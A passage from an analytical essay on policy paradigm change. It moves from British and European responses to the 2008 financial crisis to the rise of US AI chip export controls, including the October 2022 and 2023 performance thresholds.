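To explain why authority had not shifted, he compared the two crises. In the 1970s, the Treasury and a group of Keynesian economists at Cambridge dominated British economic policy, so their many critics had a single target. By 2008, the ruling ideas had defenders at the IMF, the ECB, the US Federal Reserve and many other institutions, all of which had taken credit for decades of apparent stability. The few critics had to argue with all of them at once.

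Blyth rejected the common explanation that nobody had a replacement paradigm ready. He argued that governments could have returned to the postwar practice of tightly restricting finance. He also thought it reasonable to abandon a bad theory before finding a better one, as scientists did with eugenics.

The crisis is a weaker test of Hall's theory than Blyth suggested. Hall expected authority to shift before a paradigm changed. Authority did not shift in 2008, so his theory would predict that the paradigm would survive. The crisis counts against the idea that evidence is enough to change a paradigm, but evidence could still contribute by damaging some experts' reputations and helping their rivals. Blyth's explanation would be circular if we decided who had authority by looking at who won, because authority would then always explain the result. His comparison of how many institutions held the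 old view helps avoid this, because an observer could have counted them before the outcome was known.

The euro area provides more direct evidence for his view. In *European Integration and the Political Economy of Bad Ideas*, Blyth and Matthias Matthijs describe how officials reinterpreted an earlier change to the deficit rules. The Stability and Growth Pact limited government deficits to 3 percent of output, but Germany and France broke the limit in 2003 and EU governments loosened the rules in 2005. Growth then recovered, though not necessarily because of the change. When the debt crisis came, German ministers and their allies cited the looser rules as one of its causes, and the EU adopted stricter ones.

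Debt kept rising as governments made cuts. Between 2007 and 2016, debt as a share of output doubled in Portugal and almost quadrupled in Ireland. By 2012, IMF researchers had found that each euro of spending cuts in the worst-hit countries reduced output by more than a euro. The European Commission replied that the cuts would have done less damage without talk of a euro break-up. The reply had some basis, since fear of a break-up had helped push Italian and Spanish borrowing costs to 7 percent in the summer of 2012. Still, the evidence changed minds in the IMF's research department but hardly any at the Commission or the ECB, which had staked their authority on the rules.

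### Slow change in budgets, fast change in bank regulation

In *Brother, Can You Paradigm?*, Hall (2013) replied that critics had expected too much too soon. He argued that a change on this scale needs a motivation, a means and a motor. After the Second World War, memories of the depression gave politicians the motivation, Keynes's theory gave them the means, and competition for working-class votes was the motor. After 2008, unemployment and inequality again provided a motivation. But Hall did not think a return to Keynes would be enough, because a new paradigm would also have to win over voters who had lost faith in the state and feared that helping others would leave them worse off. Politicians would have to experiment, with many false starts, so he was not surprised that no new paradigm had emerged by 2013. His explanation is plausible, but he gave no deadline, so no delay, however long,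 could prove him wrong.

Baker (2015) offered a stronger reply in *Varieties of Economic Crisis, Varieties of Ideational Change*, arguing that the crisis had brought a third-order change in financial regulation. Before the crisis, regulators mostly checked whether each bank was managing its own risks. Under the new approach, called macroprudential regulation, they treat the financial system as prone to instability and try to limit risk across the whole system, for example by making banks build up extra capital during booms.

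This change was very fast. In April 2008 an international forum of regulators was still recommending more disclosure and better risk management by banks. A year later, the G20 was calling for macroprudential regulation, and the United States, Britain and the EU later created new committees to carry it out. By contrast, six years passed in Britain between the first serious anomalies of 1973 and the election of Thatcher.

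Baker explains the difference partly by the type of crisis. When banks collapse, it is easy to persuade people that bank regulation has failed. Blaming the government's approach to growth or inflation takes a longer argument, and political parties and voters have to be convinced as well as specialists. The new regulators also had their ideas ready. A Bank of England official told Baker, "we already had the ideas in our knap sack". A team at the Bank had worked on them since 2004, and economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had been developing them since the early 2000s.

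Baker shows that the crisis changed more than Blyth allowed, but by Hall's definition the third-order change was still incomplete. The goals and assumptions changed first, while the tools and settings followed slowly and met political resistance. The change also benefited the people who made it, since the Bank of England, which had lost its regulatory role in a reform begun in 1997, gained new powers.

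Paul Tucker, deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in 2011 that officials could usually assume markets were more or less efficient when they set interest rates, but should assume the opposite when they worked on financial stability. The Bank's authority over interest rates rested on the old assumption that markets were efficient, while its new regulatory powers rested on the new assumption that they were not. The evidence of 2008 therefore had the most effect where a powerful institution stood to gain from accepting it.

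### How paradigms absorb and mix ideas

Even before the crisis, some scholars doubted that governments either keep a paradigm or replace it outright. Oliver and Pemberton's 2004 study, *Learning and Change in Twentieth-Century British Economic Policy*, traced about seventy years of policy and proposed a model with two loops. When anomalies appear, a government experiments with policy settings and tools. If that works, the paradigm stabilizes in a slightly different form. If it fails, people look for new ideas and fight over whether to build them into government. The new ideas can replace the old framework, but the government can also fit some of them into it, reject the rest, and resume experimenting. A government may go through these loops several times.

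In the 1930s the British Treasury adopted some policies that Keynes favoured, such as help for depressed regions, while remaining committed to balanced budgets. The Second World War then brought Keynesian economists into government, and the 1941 budget used their methods to control inflation. By 1944 the government had committed itself to high employment. This was a third-order change, but civil servants and advisers argued it out inside the government, without the contest between parties that Oliver and Pemberton expected from Hall's model.

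An attempt in the 1960s got less far. In 1961–62 the government set a target of 4 percent annual growth and created a national planning council. Some ministries, employers and unions resisted the policies meant to achieve the target, and in 1966 the government abandoned the target to defend the pound. Incomes policy and some other new tools survived within the Keynesian framework. Pemberton's earlier article, *Learning, governance and economic policy*, concludes from this episode that officials may learn much more than they can put into practice, because rival groups can block them.

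Oliver and Pemberton also questioned how thoroughly monetarism had taken over after 1979. They found little evidence that officials at the Treasury or the Bank of England had ever seriously embraced it, and the Bank persuaded Thatcher in 1980 not to adopt the form of monetary control that many monetarists wanted. Oliver and Pemberton concluded from this history that a paradigm is completely replaced only after a shock destroys confidence that it can be repaired. The 2008 crisis suggests that even a very large shock may not be enough.

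Wilder and Howlett (2013), in *The Politics of Policy Anomalies*, looked more closely at what makes an event an anomaly. Officials may agree that a policy has produced unexpected results but disagree about whether the fault lies in its settings, its tools, its specific objectives or its broader goals. Their diagnosis determines how much of the policy they change. After 2008, for example, they could treat banks that were too big to fail as proof that large private banks were a mistake, or only as a reason to require better plans for closing them. Wilder and Howlett call the people who control these interpretations "gatekeepers". They also argue that policymakers combine ideas from different paradigms to suit the politics of the moment, even when those ideas conflict.

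Policy can therefore change a great deal without any clear break. Scholars distinguish several ways this happens. In layering, governments add new rules on top of old ones, as the EU did when it added three sets of budget rules to the Stability and Growth Pact between 2011 and 2013. In conversion, they use an existing institution for a new purpose. In drift, a policy stays the same on paper while circumstances change its effect, as when prices rise and a fixed benefit buys less. These concepts describe real policies better than the idea of a sudden switch does, but they make it harder to say when a paradigm has ended.

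Carstensen and Matthijs tried to explain who controls such gradual change by studying British governments since Thatcher. They distinguish three kinds of power. Established ideas have power over politicians, who may feel they cannot win without accepting them. Politicians have power through ideas when they persuade others to see a problem differently, and power over ideas when they can use their offices to make their own view official and ignore alternatives.

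Established ideas constrained Labour in 1997, when it promised to put low inflation first and keep to Conservative spending plans for two years. Once secure in office, it persuaded voters that higher public spending would make the economy more productive. Health spending rose from 5.4 percent of output in 2000 to 8 percent in 2009, partly because output fell in the recession. Labour kept putting stable prices first, so Carstensen and Matthijs count the shift to higher spending as a change within neoliberalism. They interpret its 2008–09 stimulus as borrowing Keynesian tools to rescue the existing economic model.

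At the 2010 election Labour described the crisis as one of too little growth, while the Conservatives blamed too much debt. The Conservatives won the most seats and created the Office for Budget Responsibility, an independent body to check the public finances. By the 2015 election the Conservatives' view had become routine practice, and Labour wanted to extend that practice by having the office cost every major party's plans. Labour also promised that none of its new policies would require extra borrowing.

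### Signs of a change of paradigm

These cases suggest five signs to look for while events are still under way:

1. A new ranking of goals. When two goals conflict, officials give up the one they used to protect, as British governments did with full employment.
2. New tools, especially ones that make little sense under the old ranking.
3. A shift in whom politicians believe. They turn to different advisers or give decisions to a different body.
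4. An organised alternative. People with worked-out proposals have access to those in power, as the macroprudential economists did in 2008.
5. New routines. Officials build the change into their forecasts, procedures and vocabulary, and a new government keeps it.

New tools are the weakest of these signs of a paradigm change, as Labour's monetary targets of the 1970s showed. If officials defend a new tool as a temporary way to reach their old goals and drop it once the pressure eases, as most European governments did with stimulus in 2010, that counts against a change of paradigm.

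## 2016 to 2021: how AI became a race over computing power

In 2016 the US government had no settled view of what AI policy was for. The Obama White House published two reports on AI that October, which dealt mostly with research funding, jobs, fairness and safety. Over the next five years officials considered several competing ideas about AI, and control of computing power was one of the least prominent at the start.

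### Data, talent, ethics and military adoption

Many people expected data to decide which country would lead in AI. The AI systems of the time learned to recognise faces or speech from huge numbers of examples, and China had more internet users than any other country. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, compared China's data to Saudi Arabia's oil in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. Chatham House (2023), a London think tank, still listed the belief that better AI requires more data as one of four core assumptions of AI policy it wanted to challenge. Another was that AI development is a race among states.

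Others thought talent was the scarce input, because companies were competing for a small pool of researchers. This view favoured scholarships and easier visas.

A third group worried mainly about how companies and governments would use AI. In April 2018, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin raised questions about jobs, fairness and safety, which the investor Ian Hogarth quoted in *AI Nationalism*. Two months later, after employees protested against its work for the Pentagon, Google published AI principles. In May 2019, 42 countries, including the United States, endorsed AI principles drafted at the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

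The Pentagon focused more on using AI. According to Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018), the United States was ahead in military AI. Its Third Offset strategy, a plan to keep a military edge through new technology, relied on AI and autonomous systems. Project Maven, the programme that Google's employees had objected to, was already using algorithms in the fight against ISIS.

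None of these views gave chips a central place, and some experts thought hardware was irrelevant. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that AI differed from battleships and nuclear weapons because "AI is software—not hardware". It predicted many overlapping arms races, some involving violent groups as well as states, rather than a contest between two countries. If the article was right, export controls would do little to restrict AI, because software is easy to copy.

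### China's 2017 plan and the spread of the race idea

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) made it available in English within two weeks. The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. By then its core AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan a year, or about $150 billion at the time.

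The State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted China to gain a first-mover advantage. It listed "massive data resources" among the country's unique strengths, which matched what many Americans believed. It also admitted that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. American strategists would later build a policy on China's weakness in chips, but in 2017 the 2030 target got most of the attention.

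Specialists on China were calmer. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, called the target "attention-grabbing" but pointed out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any goals. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) described a commercial boom much like those elsewhere, with chatbot start-ups courting investors and mid-sized companies showing off self-driving cars. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) later took a more hostile view, arguing that all of China's industrial plans since 2006 aimed to supplant American technological leadership.

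The hostile interpretation suited the politics of 2017. In September, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In December, the Trump administration published a national security strategy that named China as a challenger to American power. Officials in both parties were also losing faith in economic engagement with China. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017. One of its examples is a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, in which the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race.

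Two Cambridge researchers warned about this language almost immediately. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), written in November 2017, considered the dangers of a race and of talking about one. Competitors in a race have a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and the risk of conflict between them grows. Race rhetoric can create these dangers even if no race exists yet, because each side prepares for what it thinks the other is doing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric reflected some real changes, including China's new ambitions.

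Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper shared the best-paper award at a major conference on AI ethics. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) brought a similar warning to foreign-policy readers, arguing that falling behind was not the main danger for each country. By then, however, more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives, and Putin's view had become common within them. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed describing AI in ways that would encourage cooperation, but they had no policy tool to support this, while those who favoured competition soon had one.

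### Why compute moved to the centre

In 2018 OpenAI researchers reported that the compute behind the largest AI training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. Two years later Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI showed what the extra compute bought, in a paper called *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and measured each model's loss, a number that shows how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. As long as a developer also enlarged the model and its supply of text, the loss followed a power law:

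L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

Here L is the loss, C is the compute used in training, C₀ is a constant, and α is about 0.05. Ten times as much compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times as much compute. These returns are poor but predictable. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate how well a much larger model would predict text before paying to train it.

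In May 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model with more than a hundred times as many adjustable parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2. GPT-3's loss stayed close to the predicted curve. It could also translate or answer questions after seeing a few examples, without special training for each task.

These results led Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University scholar who soon joined the Biden White House, to argue in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020 that the United States should shift its focus from data to computing power. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he recalled that the scaling paper "put real math behind the intuition" that only a few people had about compute. GPT-3 then gave him and others heading for the administration enough evidence to act on.

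The evidence did not fully support the conclusion. The power law predicts a model's loss, but it does not predict what the model will be able to do, let alone whether an army could use it. Kaplan and colleagues also found a similar law for the amount of training text, so data still mattered. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind concluded that the OpenAI team had underestimated the value of data and that developers should increase the amount of training data as fast as the size of their models.

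Compute was attractive, though, because it was easier to control. Anyone can copy a dataset or read a published algorithm, and researchers can move abroad, but an advanced chip is a physical object that very few factories can make. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. American and Japanese firms dominated most of the other equipment, and TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea made the most advanced chips.

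*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a policy brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued that the United States and its allies had an advantage at "nearly every step of the supply chain", while China's heavily subsidised factories were several generations behind. A few allied governments could therefore restrict China's access to advanced chips if they acted together.

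Some AI safety researchers had become interested in compute for a different reason. In The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo traces the idea of "compute governance", or controlling AI by controlling hardware, partly to a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and others. They worried that anyone might misuse AI. Triolo argues that in 2021 and 2022 this concern narrowed to China as it merged with Washington's growing interest in technological choke points. Hardware controls could then appeal both to people worried about accidents or terrorism and to people worried about China.

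### A tool tested on Huawei

By the time these arguments reached the White House, the Trump administration had already tested a way to cut a Chinese company off from advanced chips. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the maker of phones and telecoms equipment, on its Entity List, which meant American companies needed a licence to sell to it. But most chips made abroad did not count as American goods, so TSMC kept making the processors Huawei designed.

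In May 2020 the department closed part of the gap by changing the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. The new version covered chips that Huawei designed if a factory anywhere made them with American equipment or software, and practically every advanced factory used some. That August the department extended the rule to chips designed by other companies, to stop Huawei from buying substitutes. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 29 percent in 2021, partly because it had sold one of its phone brands.

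Controls on chipmaking equipment were also tightening. Wilse-Samson notes in *High Technology Competition* that ASML's EUV machines had been off limits to Chinese buyers since 2019. In December 2020 the Commerce Department added SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to the Entity List. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the whole policy as starting with individual firms and then widening to semiconductors in general.

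American officials restricted sales to Huawei because they had accused it of breaking sanctions on Iran and feared it could help China spy through telephone networks, not because of AI. But this gave later officials a legal tool that had already been tested, much as the British Treasury had tried cash limits on building programmes before applying them widely. The restrictions also showed that the United States could use a fairly small part of the supply chain to control what a Taiwanese factory sold to a Chinese customer.

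The Huawei case was weaker evidence that the same tool would work on a whole country. Huawei was one well-known company whose orders TSMC could easily identify, whereas enforcing a national ban means catching subsidiaries, middlemen and smugglers. Cutting Huawei off also gave China a strong reason to make its own chips. *China's ambitions threatened by US equipment ban* (Asia Times, 2021) reported that by March 2021 China was making an all-out effort to become independent in semiconductors but was finding this hard.

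### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. His deputy was Robert Work, who had led the Pentagon's Third Offset strategy. The other thirteen members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

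The commission published its final report, of about 750 pages, on 1 March 2021. In the opening passage, it warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." Cadence, which sells chip-design software, reprinted the passage.

The commission's most consequential proposal was to restrict exports of the machines that make chips. It wanted the controls to "protect existing technical advantages and slow the advancement of China's semiconductor industry", as Asia Times quoted it. According to Van Gerven's *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*, the commission said the United States, Japan and the Netherlands should "establish a policy of presumptive denial of export licenses" for equipment "capable of producing chips at the 16nm node and below". Presumptive denial means that officials refuse a licence unless the applicant can show a good reason to grant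 it. The 16-nanometre node was several manufacturing generations behind the best of 2021.

The commission singled out EUV lithography machines, which China already could not buy, and ArF immersion machines, an older type that ASML could still sell there. The proposal would therefore have made it harder for Chinese factories to use older machines or add more of them, as well as keeping the newest ones out of China.

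In early 2021 NSCAI had firmly adopted the idea of a race but still treated chips as one of several ways to win it. Technology controls were only part of the commission's programme. In *Technology Protection*, it asked the president for an executive order setting out principles for protecting technology, one of which was that "U.S. technology controls will not supplant investment and innovation". It also wanted a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, a new academy to train digital specialists for the government, and the automation of many intelligence tasks by 2030. In remarks reported by VentureBeat, Schmidt said winning would take "more money, more talent, stronger leadership", and did not mention compute.

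Asia Times noted that most major American media ignored the report, while Chinese political websites gave it headlines. Chinese readers therefore heard about the proposal to slow China's chip industry before most Americans did, and saw it presented as a matter of national importance.

### From CSET to the White House

CSET did more than the commission to make compute the main policy instrument. Jason Matheny, a former head of the American intelligence agencies' research arm, founded the centre in 2019. Its first large grant, $55 million, came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation especially concerned with global catastrophes and backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Matheny had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford, and he also sat on Schmidt's commission.

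In 2021 several people from CSET moved into the new administration. Matheny took a senior White House post in technology and national security. Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, who had written the centre's brief on chip supply chains, became technology advisers. Buchanan recalls that the small group, which also included Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins, arrived with the same conviction about computing power. According to Transformer, *WIRED* also traced the main work on the October 2022 export controls to people who had overlapped at CSET and in the White House science office.

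They needed the support of Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that Sullivan gave them "a lot of rope" while the pandemic and Afghanistan took up most of the White House's attention. Persuading the rest of the government took longer. In one meeting someone told Buchanan, "you've worked out the theory, but what we're doing here is practice". He accepted that a decision to cut off a country of China's size should have to go through many people.

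This shift in who held authority over policy happened very quietly. Thatcher's monetarists had needed years of public argument and an election, whereas the compute specialists, like the Bank of England economists of 2008, needed only a ready proposal. No event like the 2008 financial crash had discredited the old policy on chips, and few outsiders were following the argument.

That left the group's reasoning less tested than it might have been. Triolo complains that nobody assembled a wider range of experts on China's politics, supply chains and the chip business to consider the consequences. Buchanan's recollections partly support this. He said the best argument against the policy, which he never heard at the time, was that the underfunded bureau in charge of export controls could not enforce it. He does not find the argument convincing, but it was an obvious one to raise.

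### Expert persuasion or a sales pitch

In Buchanan's account, a few specialists understood a technical trend early, wrote down what followed from it and convinced their superiors. The dates fit reasonably well, since he published his argument for compute within months of the scaling paper and GPT-3. The policy also hurt powerful companies. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and the makers of chipmaking equipment stood to lose sales in China. It is hard to see why the government would have chosen this policy if corporate lobbying had decided the matter.

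But Buchanan is describing his own success, several years later. He also said that in 2021 he could not prove his hypotheses about AI and compute to anyone, so the evidence alone cannot explain why Sullivan accepted them. Trust in the people making the argument must have mattered too, as Blyth's work on authority would suggest. Some of the policy also came before the science. The United States restricted Huawei and pressed the Dutch over EUV machines in 2019, before Kaplan and colleagues published their results.

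The main rival account, from Transformer's article, is that technology companies promoted the race because it served them. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to keep up. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software and data services to the armed forces, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both won large contracts.

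The commission's membership also supports this view, because several commissioners worked for companies that could expect to sell more if the government followed their advice. On the day the report came out, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *AI Commission Calls for Federal Investments in Semiconductor Manufacturing and Research* (2021) applauded the commission's request for $35 billion for chip research and manufacturing. In their review of writing on the "AI cold war", He and Heeks also found critics who argued that the story exaggerates China's abilities and helps technology firms and defence contractors. But He and Heeks thought the story came mainly from officials and policy commentators habitually treating AI as a matter of national security.

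These examples show that companies had a motive to use the argument and did use it, but they are weaker evidence that it changed officials' minds. One official who looked into Altman's claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The companies also wanted different policies. Chipmakers welcomed subsidies but had good reason to dislike export controls, while an American AI developer could gain from controls that held back its Chinese rivals.

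Transformer drew much of its article from a forthcoming paper by the article's author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. It is unclear whether the paper has since appeared. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) cites a conclusion that the story of China racing for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", but credits it to Ó hÉigeartaigh alone. He also co-wrote the 2018 warning, so the two works are not independent.

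The article discloses its own interests. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's primary funder and also funds the Tarbell Center, where the author is a resident journalist. The same foundation paid for much of CSET's work, funded the think tank RAND, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei later founded. The article is not lenient towards CSET despite their shared funder, but its sympathy for safety rules and international cooperation fits the foundation's long-standing concern about catastrophic risks.

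The experts were also not entirely disinterested. The scaling paper came from a company that was raising money to train larger models, and Amodei later became a prominent advocate of chip controls. But other developers went on to build larger models and saw the improvement continue, which is better evidence about the results than anyone's motives.

The two accounts explain different parts of the paradigm. Companies did much to spread the idea of a race, which they could use to justify almost anything they wanted, from contracts to light regulation. The specialists from CSET had more influence than the companies on the decision to compete by restricting chips.

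Both groups could also draw on an old policy tradition. Glickman, in *AI and Tech Industrial Policy*, shows that semiconductors had been central to American defence strategy since the 1950s. In the 1970s the Pentagon planned to offset the Soviet Union's larger army with better technology, a strategy that depended on America's lead in microelectronics. In the 1980s the main fear was competition from Japan, and American chipmakers won subsidies and trade protection on both economic and security grounds. Official interest faded once the Japanese threat had passed and American leadership in chips seemed assured. According to Glickman, defence officials regained interest in 2016 and politicians did so with the chip shortages of 2020, just as Buchanan and his colleagues were making their case for compute.

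## 2022 to January 2025: the race written into export rules

By early 2022 the compute specialists had persuaded the White House to cut China off from advanced chips and the machines that make them. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), President Biden had approved the plan by then, although his staff knew that they would need allies to cooperate and that Nvidia might lose sales. The administration explained its reasoning publicly in September and released the rules in October.

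### "As large of a lead as possible"

Jake Sullivan set out the reasoning on 16 September 2022 at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded when his government commission closed. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said the United States had followed a "sliding scale" in key technologies, trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He thought this was no longer enough, and that in foundational technologies such as advanced chips the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

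The two approaches differ in whether officials raise the limit over time. On a sliding scale, they raise it as technology improves, so a chip they block this year can go to China a few years later. If they want the largest possible lead, they leave the limit unchanged, and each new generation of chips widens the gap between what American and Chinese companies can buy.

Officials had mostly used export controls to keep weapons technology from adversaries. Sullivan also called them a "new strategic asset" that could harm an adversary and weaken its forces. Earlier that year, the United States and its allies had cut Russia off from many technologies after it invaded Ukraine, and he said this had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment.

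To count as a third-order change, the new policy had to alter the ranking of goals as well as the tools and their settings. The tools and settings changed within a month. The ranking is harder to judge, because American governments had put security above sales before, when they kept computers from the Soviet Union and when they restricted Huawei. But they had generally let companies sell to China as a whole once the United States had a safe lead. Sullivan wanted a wider lead for its own sake and accepted that companies would lose sales. That was a new ranking, but only for a few technologies. Export controls were only one part of his strategy, alongside public investment (including $52 billion for the chip industry), skilled immigration and alliances.

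Even for chips, the new goal did not always come first. Washington could have used the foreign direct product rule to stop Dutch and Japanese companies from selling chipmaking machines to China, but it negotiated with their governments instead. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would have liked to move faster on equipment. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that exports of this equipment to China had roughly doubled after the controls began.

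### What officials believed about AGI and the race

Henry Farrell summed up the "New Washington Consensus" in four claims: competition between the United States and China is everything, AGI is right around the corner, whoever gets there first is likely to win, and America's big advantage is its control of chips. He based this summary on informal conversations in Washington and later, in Programmable Mutter, compared it with interviews that Graham Webster, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, had conducted for *WIRED*. Several officials have since given their own accounts, but all were defending a policy they had helped to make.

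The first claim overstates what Biden's officials wanted. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), they sought "competitive coexistence" with China rather than dominance, because they thought neither country could defeat the other without catastrophic harm. In mid-2025 Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast, that he opposed cutting economic ties with China and did not expect the rivalry to end with one side winning. His team had also opened talks with Beijing on the risks of AI. But rivalry did determine who could buy chips. When the host, Nathan Labenz, asked why the United States could sell chips to undemocratic Gulf states but not to China, Sullivan answered that only China had both the ability and the ambition to overtake the United States.

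Officials were also less sure about AGI than the second claim suggests. Webster found that some thought AGI or a self-improving system might arrive soon, while others had more general concerns about military and economic advantage. Sullivan called powerful AI within a few years a "distinct possibility" that policy had to allow for, but not an inevitability. Chris McGuire, one of the White House technology advisers, described a similar range of opinion in a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. Some of his colleagues were completely convinced that more compute would keep producing better AI, while he thought it a strong possibility but not a guarantee.

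On the third claim, Farrell suspects that the crucial belief was that AI would learn to improve itself, which would make the first country's lead permanent. This does not fit Sullivan well. He admitted that he had a hard time "wrapping [his] head around" ideas such as recursive self-improvement, and he declined to say whether the United States should seek strategic dominance. But he also said he wanted America to win the race to AGI, so that China could not "get there first and use it against us". Buchanan thought that even a clear lead in building AI could be wasted. He said that Britain and France invented the tank, but Germany worked out how to use it.

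The fourth claim fits best. McGuire recalled that the administration's theory in 2021 and 2022 was that AI would improve exponentially and that chips would become much more important as it did. Five companies, three of them American, made most of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment, so the government could restrict foreign-made chips as it had against Huawei.

Officials thus held a more cautious version of the compute-race paradigm than the one Farrell described. They thought decisive AI might come soon and that letting China build it first might be disastrous. Their caution matters less for policy than it might seem, because a government planning for a possibility does many of the same things as one that is certain.

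Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", and that officials had justified them by citing nuclear weapons, cryptology and other uses of the chips. The published reasons support his account of how officials justified the controls. Webster's interviews suggest that some officials had motives beyond those reasons, and the rule's technical limits also show what its designers had in mind.

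### How the October 2022 rule worked

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs most American export controls, issued the rule on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) lists the Chinese activities it was meant to hinder, among them the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, military planning and the surveillance of citizens. It had several parts:

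- Exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China. Officials would usually refuse it.
- The foreign direct product rule, tested on Huawei, now covered such chips for the whole country, and it covered a wider range of goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.
- Exporters also needed a licence for many items going into Chinese supercomputers.
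- Similar restrictions applied to equipment for making advanced chips.
- American citizens, residents and companies needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if no American goods were involved.

McGuire described the change from the Huawei policy as a simple swap. The Trump administration had denied one company almost all advanced chips, and the Biden administration denied a whole country certain types.

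To decide which chips to restrict, officials needed a measure that worked for different designs. A chip can do more calculations per second if it uses shorter numbers, so the bureau multiplied the speed by the length of the numbers in bits. It later named the result total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result applies. The limit was 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

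Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was just over the limit. The *A100 datasheet* lists its speed as 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. The datasheet also lists double that speed with "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros, but the rule counts only "dense" calculations, which don't use it. For the newer H100, Lockwood's *Peak FLOPS* calculates a dense speed of about 989 trillion, and 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the limit.

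The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Developers train large models on thousands of linked chips, so officials expected slower links to make a chip much less useful for training. The A100's link speed was exactly 600 gigabytes a second, which strongly suggests that officials set both thresholds to cover it.

These limits are relevant to Buchanan's claim. Simulations of nuclear explosions generally need 64-bit numbers, while neural networks work well with 16 bits or fewer. At 64 bits, the A100 can do at most 19.5 trillion operations a second, for a score of only 1,248. The A100 crossed the limit because it was fast at the arithmetic AI uses. The separate control on supercomputers dealt more directly with weapons design, so the stated reasons were not a pretext. But the officials who wrote the chip limit were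 clearly thinking about AI, whether or not they expected AGI.

### Workarounds and the October 2023 revision

Nvidia soon sold Chinese customers two chips that technically complied with the rule. The A800 was an A100 with its link speed cut to 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800 was an H100 with a similar cut. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA A100 SXM vs NVIDIA A800 Full Specs* lists the same 16-bit speed for the A800 and the A100. Both Chinese versions exceeded the rule's processing threshold of 4,800, but their links were too slow to meet the second condition, so Nvidia could sell them without a licence.

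In October 2023 the government closed this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that officials had learned of chips that could train AI models almost as well as the restricted ones. The bureau dropped the link-speed test and added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

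The new measure was meant to stop companies from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a designer split an A100 into three, each part would score 1,664, far below 4,800, but a buyer who linked all three would have nearly the same computing power. The density of each part would still be about 6, because its score and area would both be a third of the original's. The 2023 rule therefore restricted data-centre chips that scored 4,800 or more, as well as those that scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 5.92.

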